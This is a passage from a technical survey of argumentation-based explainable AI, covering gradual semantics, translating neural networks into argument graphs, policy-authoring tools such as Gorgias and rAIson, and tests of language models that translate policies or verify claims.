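In practice, the choice may matter less than these extremes suggest. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) tested a system that gets its weighted arguments from a language model, and found that quadratic energy performed slightly worse than DF-QuAD. But an average over many claims can hide individual cases where the two methods lead to different decisions. If the hospital keeps patients whose score is above 0.55, it keeps the patient in the first row under DF-QuAD but sends them home under quadratic energy.

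Numbers are also a poor way to express a prohibition. Suppose penicillin starts at 0.5 and the allergy attacks it with strength 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, three trivial supporting arguments at 0.6 each (it is cheap, in stock and easy to swallow) bring penicillin to 0.52, above where it started. Numbers can also understate the effect of a correction. If all four arguments in the original penicillin example start at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives each a final strength of 0.33. When the pharmacist deletes the family doctor's report, Dung's semantics accept penicillin, but its DF-QuAD strength rises only to 0.375, because the allergy argument keeps some strength even though an undisputed argument attacks it. An author should therefore write prohibitions as rules and keep numerical strengths for reasons that people trade off against one another.

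### Checking the starting scores

A starting score can come from an expert's judgement, from counting (such as the share of reviewers who praise a film's acting), from a language model or from training on data. An expert can usually defend a ranking, for example that the fever matters more than the blood test, but would struggle to explain why the fever deserves 0.8 and not 0.75. Neither formula makes a strength of 0.6 mean a 60% probability. To treat strengths as probabilities, someone would have to compare them with outcomes in many patients.

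A reader can still check whether the decision depends on the exact numbers. In the overnight example, support leads by 0.2, so a starting score of β gives a final strength of 0.2 + 0.8β. If the hospital keeps patients who score at least 0.5, the decision is the same for every starting score from 0.375 upwards. Two doctors who would start at 0.4 and 0.7 therefore don't need to settle their difference. With a starting score of 0.5, the blood test would have to be stronger than 0.8 to send the patient home, and doctors can discuss whether it is that strong.

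A person reading the arguments can also check for the same reason written twice, which no formula can detect. The third row of the table could have arisen because someone entered "high fever" and "temperature of 39.5" as separate supporters. Both methods would then count one fact twice, and under quadratic energy the score rises from 0.52 to 0.75.

Learned scores are harder to question. *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* (2021) describes a program that builds small argument graphs from data. A learned starting score is whatever value helped the graph predict well, so a reader can test the predictions but cannot ask anyone why the score is 0.3. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, raise a similar doubt about neural networks, because a starting score is supposed to express a prior judgement but a network's parameters begin as random numbers.

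### Reading a neural network as arguments

A feed-forward neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Potyka showed that this calculation is itself a gradual semantics:

| In the network | In the weighted bipolar framework |
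|---|---|
| Neuron | Argument |
| Connection with a positive weight | Support |
| Connection with a negative weight | Attack |
| Bias | Starting score |
| Output of the neuron | Final strength |

The translation uses the logistic activation function φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A bias b becomes the starting score β = φ(b), so a bias of 0 becomes 0.5. The final strength of an argument a is

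σ(a) = φ( ln(β(a) / (1 − β(a))) + Σ w(b, a) × σ(b) )

where the sum covers all attackers and supporters b, and w(b, a) is the weight of the connection. With weights of 1 and −1, the overnight example comes out at 0.55. Working through the arguments layer by layer repeats the network's own calculation exactly, so this is a complete explanation in the terms of Čyras and colleagues. The semantics also has almost all of the fourteen properties. The exception is that arguments with a starting score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change.

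The formula can also be applied to graphs with cycles by repeating the calculation until the strengths settle. Potyka proved that they always settle if the largest weight times the largest number of attackers and supporters of any argument is below 4. In an example where the product is 4.2, the strengths end up alternating between two sets of values.

Whether the translation is exact depends on the activation function. Many networks use ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Under the mapping that Kim and Lee give for ReLU, a negative bias becomes a starting score of 0, and translating back gives a bias of 0. If a neuron has a bias of −3 and its inputs total 2, it outputs 0 in the network, but the corresponding argument has a strength of 2. Claims of an exact translation should therefore be limited to invertible activation functions, such as the logistic function.

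Potyka acknowledges that even an exact translation is of little help to a human reader. A network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers (those between input and output) of 100 neurons each, and one output has 13,100 connections, and the graph has an attack or support for every one of them. The argument for a hidden neuron also has only a number, with no sentence for a person to dispute as a pharmacist can in the hospital example.

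### Merging neurons to get a readable graph

*SpArX* (2023) reduces the size of the graph by merging neurons before translating the network. The program runs the network on a dataset, groups the neurons in each hidden layer that tend to have similar outputs, and replaces each group with one neuron. In the version Kim and Lee describe, the merged neuron gets the average of the group's biases and incoming weights and the sum of the group's outgoing weights. Suppose two neurons with outputs of 0.7 and 0.9 support the same conclusion with weights of 2 and 3. Together they contribute 4.1. A merged neuron with an output of about 0.8 and a weight of 5 contributes about 4.0, which is nearly the same.

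Merging can also hide a conflict. If two neurons are always active together, and one supports the conclusion with weight 4 while the other attacks it with weight −4, the merged weight is 0. The output is still right, but a reader sees no connection where the original network had both strong support and a strong attack.

Researchers measure two kinds of error. Input-output unfaithfulness is the sum of the squared differences between the outputs of the original and merged networks. Structural unfaithfulness does the same for the hidden layers, comparing each neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two errors differ greatly. A network that classifies irises from four measurements has hidden layers of two and three neurons.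 Merging leaves one neuron in each hidden layer and cuts the connections from 23 to 8, yet the three outputs change by at most 0.01. In the original network, each hidden layer has a highly active neuron, with outputs of 0.83 and 1.00. The merged neurons have outputs of only 0.0142 and 0.0001, so a reader of the smaller graph would conclude that the hidden arguments barely matter.

Peacock and colleagues then tested systematically what merging preserves, using datasets on irises, diabetes, cancer and COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They scored how much each argument and each connection influenced the output, before and after merging. The scores for arguments held up fairly well. After half the neurons were merged away, 64% to 73% of the ten most influential arguments were still in the top ten. For connections the figure was generally around 30%, even though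 these networks had at most ten neurons per hidden layer. It sometimes rose with heavier merging, probably because few connections were left outside the top ten. The low figure for connections is awkward for the whole approach, because the connections are the attacks and supports, and without them the graph is only a list of influential features.

Kim and Lee address one source of the damage. When a program merges all layers using outputs from the original network, errors made in early layers accumulate in later ones. Their method merges one layer at a time and recalculates the outputs that the next layer will receive before merging it. They tested it on 569 breast tumour samples with 30 features each. In a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell by about 21%, from 0.0131 to 0.0104, while structural unfaithfulness fell by about 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084.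 The method therefore helps the predictions more than the explanation. A 20-layer network is far larger than 569 samples require, so the size of the gain may not carry over to networks that people would actually use.

### Graphs fitted from the outside

Another approach is to build a separate argument graph that imitates the model's decisions, leaving the model's internals alone. The usual measure of success is fidelity, which *NN2Rules* (2022) defines as the fraction of test cases in which the extracted rules and the network give the same answer.

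The natural alternative to an argument graph is a decision tree, which many people consider readable without further explanation. A tree sends every case down exactly one branch, so it may need several copies of an exception that applies in several places. In an argument graph, one rule can attack another wherever both apply. Vilone and Longo (2022) compared the two on five datasets in *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method for the Automatic Formation of an Abstract Argumentation Framework*. Their argument graphs usually needed fewer rules than the trees, but the trees did better on other measures, including fidelity to the model. Vilone and Longo made the comparison again for dense neural networks in *Evaluating Argumentation Graphs as Global Explainable Surrogate Models for Dense Neural Networks* (2025). An explanation can have fewer rules simply because it leaves out part of the model's behaviour,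 so rule counts are only comparable between explanations with similar fidelity.

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) starts from the data. The method divides each feature into ranges, such as "age under 6.5", and treats each range as an argument. A causal discovery algorithm uses statistical tests to identify which features might influence which others. Positive correlations along the resulting links become supports and negative ones become attacks, and ranges of the same feature attack each other. The method then converts the supports into additional attacks and computes semi-stable extensions.

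| Dataset | Records | First graph | Graph after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 891 | 17 arguments, 15 supports, 17 attacks | 18 arguments, 57 attacks |
| Pima diabetes patients | 768 | 17 arguments, 13 supports, 13 attacks | 18 arguments, 100 attacks |

The first graphs are small enough to read, but the conversion removes much of that readability because most of the attacks that determine the extensions come from combining links. The extensions are short lists of features, and the paper presents two for the Titanic. One links survival to being female, in first class and paying a moderate fare. The other links death to being male, in third class and paying a low fare, so a man in first class fits neither. Both also contain "age under 6.5", so the second describes the death of a small boy, although the accompanying explanation mentions only sex, class and fare.

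Salgado and colleagues checked their results against a decision tree and SHAP, a method that scores each feature's contribution to a model's predictions. The same features came out as important, including sex, class and age in the Titanic data. Salgado and colleagues did not measure fidelity, which they list as future work, and their method gives little reason to expect it because the program builds the graph from the dataset without using the model. Two models trained on the same passengers would get the same explanation even if their predictions differed for half of them. The graph is better understood as a set of hypotheses about the data, and the paper calls its explanations plausible hypotheses.

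### Can a readable stand-in be trusted?

A stand-in that differs from the model must be wrong about it somewhere, and readers usually can't tell where. Because the stand-in is easy to follow, they may also trust it more than they should. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, a study of ways to explain an AI system that advises on ventilator settings, physicians raised this objection to an explanation made of rules that approximated the system. They unanimously recommended dropping it. One wrote "False security," and the group feared that less experienced colleagues would learn incorrect or unvalidated rules from it.

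One reply is that an approximation can still help find faults. If a stand-in contains a suspicious rule, such as one that treats patients differently by postcode, an auditor can change the postcode in some test cases and see whether the model's answer changes. But the absence of a suspicious rule does not show that the model is free of faults, because the stand-in may have missed them.

Another reply is to measure fidelity and publish it, but a single percentage can mislead. Suppose a model that answers yes or no is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a stand-in agrees with it in all 900 correct cases and in 20 of the wrong ones. Fidelity is 92%. In the other 80 cases, the stand-in gives good reasons for the right answer while the model has given the wrong one, which is when someone would want to know what the model was doing. *NN2Rules* therefore reports fidelity on the model's errors separately.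 Fidelity is also only one of the qualities to check. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) used eight measures to compare five ways of extracting rules.

An argument graph drawn from a trained model can give the same answers as the model for different reasons. *Computational argumentation* (2024), a collection edited by Kakas, Michael and Dietz, includes work by Albini and colleagues on "descriptive accuracy", the requirement that an explanation's contents correspond to the system's internal workings. They define three versions of it for probabilistic classifiers and test several explanation methods against them. For neural networks, structural unfaithfulness partly checks this correspondence, but it compares the outputs of neurons and so can miss the loss of attacks and supports that Peacock and colleagues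 found. A more direct test is to intervene on the model. If the graph shows a feature attacking a conclusion, strengthening that feature in the model should make the conclusion less likely. Salgado and colleagues plan tests of this kind.

The objection does not apply if the argument graph makes the decisions itself. *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* describes small graphs that are meant to do this, as classifiers with no hidden model behind them. If such a graph predicts about as well as the network, it is the better choice for decisions that people need to inspect. If it predicts less well, the people responsible have to decide how much accuracy to give up for reasons they can check.

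## Programming environments for developers and for people who do not code

The people who know a policy best, such as a ward manager or a lawyer, usually can't write it as Gorgias or ASPIC+ rules. A programmer can, but may misread the policy. Some authoring tools help programmers write and test rules faster. Others replace the code with tables or questions, so that the people who know the policy can write it themselves.

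The main authoring tools for Gorgias follow SoDA (Software Development for Argumentation), a method that Spanoudakis, Kakas and Moraitis proposed in *Applications of Argumentation* in 2016. Users start with general situations, work towards specific ones, and decide which options are acceptable in each.

### From a written policy to a table

Kakas and Spanoudakis (2024), in *Explainable AI via Argumentation*, a summer-school course, teach the method with an assistant that decides whether to let phone calls through. The user has four wishes:

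- Calls normally go through.
- At work, the assistant rejects unknown numbers.
- When the user is busy at work, it also rejects known numbers, except in a family emergency.
- The manager's calls always go through.

The author first lists the options, "allow" and "deny", which become the columns of a table. She then adds a row for each basic scenario, meaning a situation that makes one or more options possible, and ticks those options. Further rows add conditions to earlier ones and narrow the choice. The course's first attempt looks like this:

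| Level | Scenario | Deny | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At work | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | At work, unknown number | ✓ | |
| 2 | At work, busy | ✓ | |
| 3 | At work, busy, family call | | ✓ |
| 3 | At work, busy, manager's call | | ✓ |

A row with two ticks is a conflict, and the author asks what else she would need to know to choose. Kakas and colleagues describe how this works in Gorgias-B, a desktop program for the method. Its "Resolve conflicts" button turns red when the current level contains a conflict. Clicking it opens the next level, which lists the scenarios where options still conflict. For each scenario, the author selects the option she prefers and can add a condition if her preference depends on one.

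The table's five rows then translate into eight rules. Ticks in a basic row become rules for options, and narrower rows become priorities between those rules. When a row reverses an earlier one, as the family row reverses the "busy" row, it also produces a priority between two priorities, like c1 in the salary policy.

### Testing the policy

The last step is to try out situations and compare the answers with what the user wanted. Under Gorgias's definitions, if the author has declared that "allow" and "deny" conflict, the eight rules do not give the wanted answer in several cases.

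| Call | What the user asked for | What the rules give |
|---|---|---|
| At home | Allow | No answer |
| At work, not busy, known number | Allow | Dilemma |
| At work, busy, family emergency from an unknown number | Unclear | Dilemma |
| At work, not busy, manager on an unknown number | Allow | Deny |

The system reaches no decision about the call at home because every rule requires the user to be at work. The second call produces a dilemma because the rules don't encode "normally" as a preference. In the third, the emergency rule takes priority over the rule about being busy, but nobody ranked it against the rule about unknown numbers. The policy as written rejects this call because the exception covers only known numbers, but a user whose daughter is calling from a borrowed phone would probably want to answer.

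The manager's call is the most serious failure because the rules give a single, wrong answer and nothing draws attention to the error. The exception for the manager applies only when the user is busy, although the user wanted it to apply always. The course's second version fixes this by giving the manager's calls a basic row of their own, with priority over the reason for denying calls at work. The course's travel assistant starts with the same kind of mistake. The user never takes a taxi when short of money, but the first table applies this only when it is cold and raining and there is a bus stop nearby.

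A full repair of the call policy would start with a row that covers every call, set "allow" as the preferred option there, and let more specific rows override that preference. This version of the policy takes thirteen rules: two for the options, five that set priorities between those two, and six that set priorities between the five. One of the last six settles the case of the borrowed phone.

A simple way to find such faults is to vary the conditions that each sentence of the policy doesn't mention. "The manager's calls always go through" mentions neither the number nor whether the user is busy, so the author should test all four combinations.

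### Tools for developers

Gorgias Cloud is a web-based environment for people who write Gorgias code themselves. Spanoudakis, Gligoris and colleagues explain in *Gorgias Cloud* that the editor has templates for option rules, priorities and assumptions, and that developers can store test scenarios alongside the policy. The execution panel shows the code next to the result of a query. The result includes the labels of the rules behind the answer and a near-English version for checking against the original requirements.

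Spanoudakis and colleagues show how this helps with debugging, using a social media assistant that can hide a post, mark it as important or give it default priority. In one test, the manager has posted something about politics, but the facts don't include whether the post is positive or negative. A query about hiding the post succeeds, and the output marks "negative" as an assumption that someone needs to confirm. Under the same rules, a query about marking the post as important also succeeds if the post is positive. A developer who ran only the first query would miss this alternative, as in the salary example.

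Other programs can query Gorgias Cloud through its programming interface. Kakas and Spanoudakis show students how to paste the interface's documentation into a standard tool that generates the connecting code in any of 50 programming languages. A hospital's booking system could then use a Gorgias policy without containing any Gorgias code.

For ASPIC+, developers can use TOAST (The Online Argument Structures Tool), which consists of a web form and a service for other programs. The form has separate fields for axioms, premises, rules, preferences and contraries. The hospital rules from earlier go in almost unchanged:

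```
[h1] infection => penicillin;
[h3] allergic => ~[h1];
```

The second line is the undercutting attack, which has the guideline rule's label where an ordinary conclusion would go. The preference `[h6] < [h4]` ranks the doctor's report below the clinic's. The developer then chooses a semantics and either the last-link or the weakest-link principle, and enters the conclusion to test. The principle is a setting on the form, so the developer can easily compare the two orderings on the same knowledge base.

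PyArg, an open-source Python package that AnneMarie Borg and Daphne Odekerken presented in 2022, covers more formalisms: abstract graphs, ASPIC+ and assumption-based argumentation. Its web interface draws the graph and shows the extensions. It suits a developer who wants to compare semantics before choosing one, or to run argumentation inside a larger Python program. TOAST and PyArg both calculate what follows from the rules, but they do not lead an author through a policy as SoDA does, so the developer has to think of the situations to test.

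### Tables and questions in place of code

Web-Gorgias-B puts the SoDA table in a web browser. *Web-Gorgias-B*, by Spanoudakis, Kostis and Mania, uses the example of a professional called Ralf who creates a policy for handling phone calls. He types an option in ordinary words, such as "deny the call without explanation", and the program proposes a formal version that he can accept, edit or clear. He then ticks the acceptable options in each row, and the program turns four rows into twelve Gorgias rules.

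The tool adds two features to the basic method. First, an author can mark one acceptable option as the default. When Ralf is with his family and a business call comes in, he may allow or reject it, but rejecting is the default. A more specific row for calls from his boss can still override this default. Without defaults, Ralf would have to leave "allow" out of the business row, and his boss's call could then end in a dilemma.

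Second, when the program proposes a row for a conflicting combination of scenarios, the author can mark the combination as impossible, and the program stops proposing it. For example, Ralf might rule out a call during family time that is both a family call and a business call. But if his sister is also a client, that combination is possible, and her call leads to a dilemma that the table no longer shows.

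To test the policy, Ralf opens the execution view, picks the conditions that hold and clicks "Explore All Options". This returns every option the policy permits, so he can't make the developer's mistake of querying only one option.

Web-Gorgias-B also restricts a narrower row to the options that its parent row allows. This would cause trouble in an eye clinic example that Kakas and colleagues give. A red eye is compatible with all four diseases in their table. Pain and disturbed vision narrow the choice to two forms of uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. If the patient has also had eye surgery, the right answer is an infected suture, the most severe of the four, which the previous row had ruled out. An author using Web-Gorgias-B would have to keep the infection ticked in the broader row and use defaults to rank it below the others. Spanoudakis and colleagues list removing the restriction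 as future work.

In rAIson, the platform behind the salary example, authors don't fill in a table but answer questions about the options, the scenarios that support each one, and their preferences where options conflict. rAIson then generates the Gorgias code, and authors can test the policy on a run screen or through a programming interface.

In basic mode, the conditions are sentences such as "the offered salary is low". The program treats each sentence as a unit, so someone else has to determine whether an offer is low. In advanced mode, the author can replace the sentences with formulas. Moraitis and colleagues suggest that a human resources manager could write a policy in words and a technical colleague could then make it precise.

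Their own example shows how much that second step can change. If O is the offer and E the expected salary, the advanced version defines the conditions like this:

| Wording in basic mode | Formula in advanced mode |
|---|---|
| Above the expected salary | O ≥ E |
| Low | O ≤ 0.7 × E |
| Close to the expected salary | 0.7 × E < O < E |
| Raises bring the salary well above the expected level within two years | O × (1 + yearly raise)² > 1.5 × E |

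The first three conditions can't overlap, so both dilemmas in the worded policy disappear. But the last formula leaves almost no room for the good-raises exception. An applicant who expects 40,000 and is offered 36,000 would need raises of more than 29% a year for the agent to accept. The manager who wrote "well above" may have meant something much more modest, and should see results for a few realistic offers before approving the formulas.

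Moraitis and colleagues promise "absolute reliability" in the platform's reasoning. This can only apply to the step from rules to decision, and that step would be just as reliable if the formula were badly chosen. They report that rAIson supports several dozen options, several hundred decision rules and several thousand lines of generated code. In May 2026, it was open for beta testing, and its makers planned to sell access through Amazon Marketplace.

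### What the usability study measured

Spanoudakis and colleagues tested Web-Gorgias-B with fifteen people connected to their laboratories at the Technical University of Crete: seven teaching staff, five postgraduates and three undergraduates. Two of the staff were AI professors who understood the basics of argumentation but had never used the system, and the rest did not work in AI. After a ten-minute tutorial and a chance to ask questions, each participant worked alone to write another policy of similar difficulty.

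The participants then filled in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire with ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", that produces a score from 0 to 100. The mean was 69.33, the median 70 and the standard deviation 16.73. Spanoudakis and colleagues conclude that their tool is more usable than average, since the average across past studies of other systems is 68. The data are not sufficient to support that conclusion. With fifteen people and such varied scores, a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 60 to 79, so the tool could be somewhat below average or well above it.

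The bigger gap is that the study doesn't show whether the participants' policies were correct. Spanoudakis and colleagues report that all the participants "successfully authored their policy", but they don't say how they judged success or give results from running the policies on test cases. Someone could write the faulty call policy, enjoy using the tool and rate it highly without noticing that the policy turns the manager away. The participants also wrote only one small policy, shortly after seeing a similar one, so the study doesn't show how they would manage with fifty rows or with a table that someone else wrote.

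A better test would be to give people a policy in plain English, have them enter it into the tool, and run the result on cases they had not seen, including cases where exceptions overlap. A second group could write the same policy in a spreadsheet or as ordinary rules. Comparing how many wrong answers each group's policies produce would show whether the tool helps people express what they mean, which matters more than whether they like it.

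Spanoudakis and colleagues improved the tool based on comments from a few earlier test users, who thought aloud while using it. Web designers found the screens too crowded, which led to separate views for beginners and experts. An argumentation expert noticed that the program proposed combinations that could never happen, and suggested the button for marking them as impossible.

### Logical English

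Logical English takes a different route to rules that people can read. The computer scientist Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, developed it with colleagues as a controlled natural language, and a program translates its sentences into a logic program. The author first declares sentence patterns, such as "*a phone* rejects *a call*", and then writes rules with them:

```
a phone rejects a call
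if the owner of the phone is at work
and the call is from an unknown number
and it is not the case that
    the call is from the manager.
```

A lawyer can read this rule without training, whereas the Gorgias version consists of labels, brackets and priorities between labels. The rule also includes its own exception. In Gorgias, the reader has to find the priority that lets the manager's call through, and that priority may be far down the file.

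The drawback of Logical English is that to add an exception, the author has to edit every rule it affects, while in Gorgias she can add a priority and leave the old rules alone. Logical English also has no built-in way to weigh one rule against another. If one rule allows a call and another rejects it, the program can derive both conclusions, and it doesn't mark them as a dilemma unless the author has written a rule to detect the conflict. Dung showed that a logic program with negation as failure can be read as an argumentation framework, so Logical English and Gorgias differ less in what they can express than in what the author has to write and what the reader sees.

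Logical English is a good choice for a statute or contract whose text already states its exceptions, because the rules can follow the wording closely. SoDA is better for a policy that is mainly unwritten, because its search for conflicts brings out preferences that the person has never put into words. COGNICA combines readable input in controlled natural language with reasoning by argument.

### Finding faults and keeping large policies up to date

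The tools differ in how much they find without being asked.

| Tool | Missing scenario | Unintended dilemma | Priorities that interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorgias Cloud | A test finds no solution for any option | Queries succeed for two conflicting options | The result lists the priorities behind each answer |
| TOAST and PyArg | No argument supports any of the options | Preferred extensions contain different options | The developer changes the preferences or the ordering and compares results |
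| Web-Gorgias-B | "Explore All Options" returns nothing | The program proposes a row for each conflicting combination | New rows appear when a new scenario conflicts with an old one |
| rAIson | The run screen offers no option | The conflict questions ask for a preference | The questions continue at the level of priorities |
| Logical English | The query has no answer | Separate queries give conflicting answers | There are no priorities, but exceptions can contradict each other |

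Web-Gorgias-B and rAIson are better at finding dilemmas because they look for conflicts while the author is still writing. No tool in the table can detect a wrong preference, which only someone who knows the intended answer can find. For example, the manager's call from an unknown number creates no conflict when the user isn't busy, so a program that searches for conflicts won't flag it.

The work also grows faster than the number of conditions. Twenty conditions that can occur independently form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The author only has to look at combinations where the preferred options differ, and can dismiss many as impossible, but someone who knows the subject has to judge each one. Having more options also adds work. Kakas and Spanoudakis give students a policy for choosing among twelve games according to a child's age and the number of players. For older children, it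 prefers two of the games when there are two players and the other seven when there are more. Written as priorities between individual games, this takes fourteen rules in each direction. rAIson can therefore handle options in groups.

For the eye clinic prototype, an ophthalmologist at a public hospital in Paris put her knowledge of more than 80 diseases into spreadsheet tables. An expert using Gorgias-B then took "many months" to turn the tables into Gorgias rules by hand, according to Spanoudakis and colleagues, and the prototype grew to more than 3,000 rules. Automatic translation would remove most of this manual work and the copying errors that come with it, but it would not reduce the time the doctor spends deciding which disease fits which symptoms. GAID, a gynaecology assistant whose makers also gathered its knowledge with SoDA, covers 137 diseases and over a thousand symptoms, test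 results and other parameters. That is probably more options than rAIson's makers mean by "several dozen".

Later changes bring some of this work back. In one exercise, Kakas and Spanoudakis ask students to extend the call assistant so that it lets family calls through whenever the user is at work. The new rule is only one sentence, but it conflicts with two rows, one about being busy and one about unknown numbers. The model answer resolves the first conflict but not the second, so a call from a relative's new number ends in a dilemma. Experienced teachers missed this case in a table of seven rows, so a hospital should expect to miss some in a table of several hundred.

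Rules are easier to maintain if the author saves every test case with its correct answer, reruns them all after each change, and records where each rule came from. Gorgias Cloud supports this testing with stored scenarios. Carneades, an open-source argumentation service, lets authors attach descriptions to arguments and to the reusable patterns behind them. These descriptions can include links to legislation and policy documents, according to Gordon's *The Carneades Web Service*. When a guideline changes, the author can then look up the arguments that cite it. Users' corrections can also teach a system new preferences, but each correction adds a rule that the author has to check against the rest.

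## Turning text into arguments with language models

An expert spent many months turning the eye clinic's tables into Gorgias rules. A large language model can attempt the same job in minutes, but it can also misread a policy and express the mistake in fluent sentences. Researchers use language models to produce arguments in three ways, which differ in what decides the answer:

- Translation: a model turns a written policy into rules. A symbolic program applies the rules, and this step decides the answer.
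- Generation: a model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores them. A formula combines the scores, and this step decides the answer.
- Extraction: a model has already written a text that contains its conclusion. Another program draws an argument graph from the text, which people can use to check the conclusion but which did not produce it.

### COGNICA's controlled language

COGNICA began as a way to test a theory of how people reason with everyday "if" sentences. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) presents an early web version that accepts such sentences in a controlled natural language and reasons about them with Gorgias. In *LLM-COGNICA*, Koumi and Kakas (2026) add one language model to translate an ordinary written policy into the controlled language and another to put COGNICA's explanation into more natural English.

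The controlled language has seven sentence patterns:

| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NORMALLY X | X is the default when no condition applies |
| IF A THEN X | A is a sufficient reason for X |
| IF A THEN MAYBE X | A is a weak reason for X |
| IF A THEN ALWAYS X | A is a strong reason for X and overrides weaker rules |
| IF A THEN X UNLESS B IN SUCH CASES Y | A leads to X, but to Y if B also holds |
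| ONLY IF A THEN MAYBE X | X requires A, but A does not guarantee X |
| ONLY IF A THEN X UNLESS B IN SUCH CASES MAYBE X | X requires A, except when B holds |

The wording also sets the priorities. A rule with ALWAYS is stronger than a plain IF rule, which is stronger than a rule with MAYBE. A failed ONLY IF condition for X outweighs any plain IF rule in favour of X. Authors don't have to write separate priorities like those in the salary policy, but one wrong word can change which rule takes priority.

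Koumi and Kakas use a policy for handling requests as their example. The table shortens both the policy and its translation.

| | Policy | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone should make requests via the helpdesk | IF via helpdesk THEN accept |
| 2 | Informal requests go to the helpdesk, except those from department managers | IF informal THEN redirect UNLESS from a manager IN SUCH CASES accept |
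| 3 | In general, managers' requests should always succeed | IF from a manager THEN ALWAYS accept |
| 4 | Only collaborating agents' requests can succeed | ONLY IF from a collaborator THEN accept |
| 5 | Requests without the necessary approvals must go back | IF NOT approvals THEN ALWAYS return |

Suppose someone who is not a collaborator sends a request via the helpdesk. Rule 1 supports accepting it and rule 4 supports rejecting it. Rule 4 is stronger, so COGNICA rejects the request and gives the reason. If a manager who is a collaborator sends a request without the approvals, rules 3 and 5 conflict. Both contain ALWAYS, so COGNICA reports a dilemma, and the developer has to decide whether managers need approvals too.

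Suppose the language model had left ALWAYS out of rule 5. Rule 3 would then be stronger than rule 5, and COGNICA would accept the manager's unapproved request without reporting any conflict.

### How often the translation was wrong

Koumi and Kakas tested the translation step on 550 policies written by language models. OpenAI's o3-mini translated them, and a manual review found that 203 of the translations (37%) needed changes. Translations of longer policies needed changes more often. About three quarters of the policies had no more than three sentences, so the share needing changes would probably be higher for hospital guidelines.

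The model's clearest weakness was judging how strong a rule should be. When policies combined ordinary sufficient conditions with strong ones, 91% of the translations needed changes. The model often handled exceptions well, but it misused ALWAYS when a policy implied a rule's strength across several sentences instead of stating it.

Koumi and Kakas also measured how closely each translation matched its original in meaning, using two programs that turn texts into lists of numbers and compare them. These similarity scores were of little use for finding errors, because roughly 35% to 40% of translations needed changes whether the score was high or low. One would expect this if many errors involve a word like ALWAYS, which hardly alters the similarity of two texts but can reverse a decision.

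Both o3-mini and o4-mini, which the system now uses, are old models from the first half of 2025. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, so the test is a better guide to where translations go wrong than to how often they do today.

A test of a newer model on a related task suggests that a strict format can easily prevent some errors. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, had Gemini 3.7 Flash add details to 112 argument graphs. Some fields had a fixed list of permitted values, and the model never entered anything else in them. For the type of argument, the model was only told informally to use a standard classification, and it entered invalid types for 27 of 385 arguments. COGNICA has a syntax check to prevent errors of this sort, but a rule can fit one of the seven patterns and still misrepresent the policy.

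### When "maybe" is the right answer

Koumi and Kakas also compared how COGNICA and o3-mini reason from the same translated rules. In each of 80 queries, a necessary condition was unknown, a possible exception was unknown, or two equally strong rules conflicted. COGNICA answered "maybe" to all 80. o3-mini did so 40% of the time, or 41% with more reasoning effort, and otherwise gave a definite yes or no.

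COGNICA's rules of reasoning require "maybe" in all these cases, so its perfect score, which Koumi and Kakas expected, doesn't measure accuracy. "Maybe" is clearly right when two equally strong rules conflict, because a definite answer would hide the dilemma.

COGNICA's caution is more debatable when an exception is merely possible. A receptionist who knows that the clinic opens on weekdays except public holidays will tell a caller that it opens on Tuesday without checking the calendar. Logical English, which uses negation as failure, works the same way. Caution makes sense for a possible allergy, but in routine matters it could make people check one unlikely exception after another.

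### Arguments for and against a claim

Argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs) don't need a written policy. The user enters a claim, and the system judges whether it is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. In the two-layer version, it then writes a supporter and an attacker for each of these. The prompt allows it to decline if it finds no convincing argument.
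2. The model scores how convincing each argument is. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate that it is true.
3. DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the system answers "true" if the claim ends above 0.5.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* includes an example claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. Working backwards through DF-QuAD gives an initial score of about 0.71, which already favoured "true", so the arguments added only about 0.04.

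The test results suggest this is typical. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the one-layer version. "Chain-of-thought" means the model reasons in steps before answering, and "confidence alone" means it only estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

| Model and type of claim | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Confidence alone | ArgLLM, model's own starting score | ArgLLM, neutral starting score |
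|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, questions needing several steps | 77 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical exam questions | 74 | 72 | 71 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-4o, medical exam questions | 85 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 74 |

When the claim's starting score was the model's own confidence estimate, ArgLLMs did about as well as that estimate alone. When the claim started from a neutral score, so that the result depended on the arguments, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower than with the confidence estimate alone. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from a starting score that the graph of reasons shown to the user does not explain.

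These models are also old, but the gap appeared again in a November 2026 test with a recent model. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. Direct answering was right on 74.4% of the questions, while ArgLLMs with a neutral starting score were right on 65.7% with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two.

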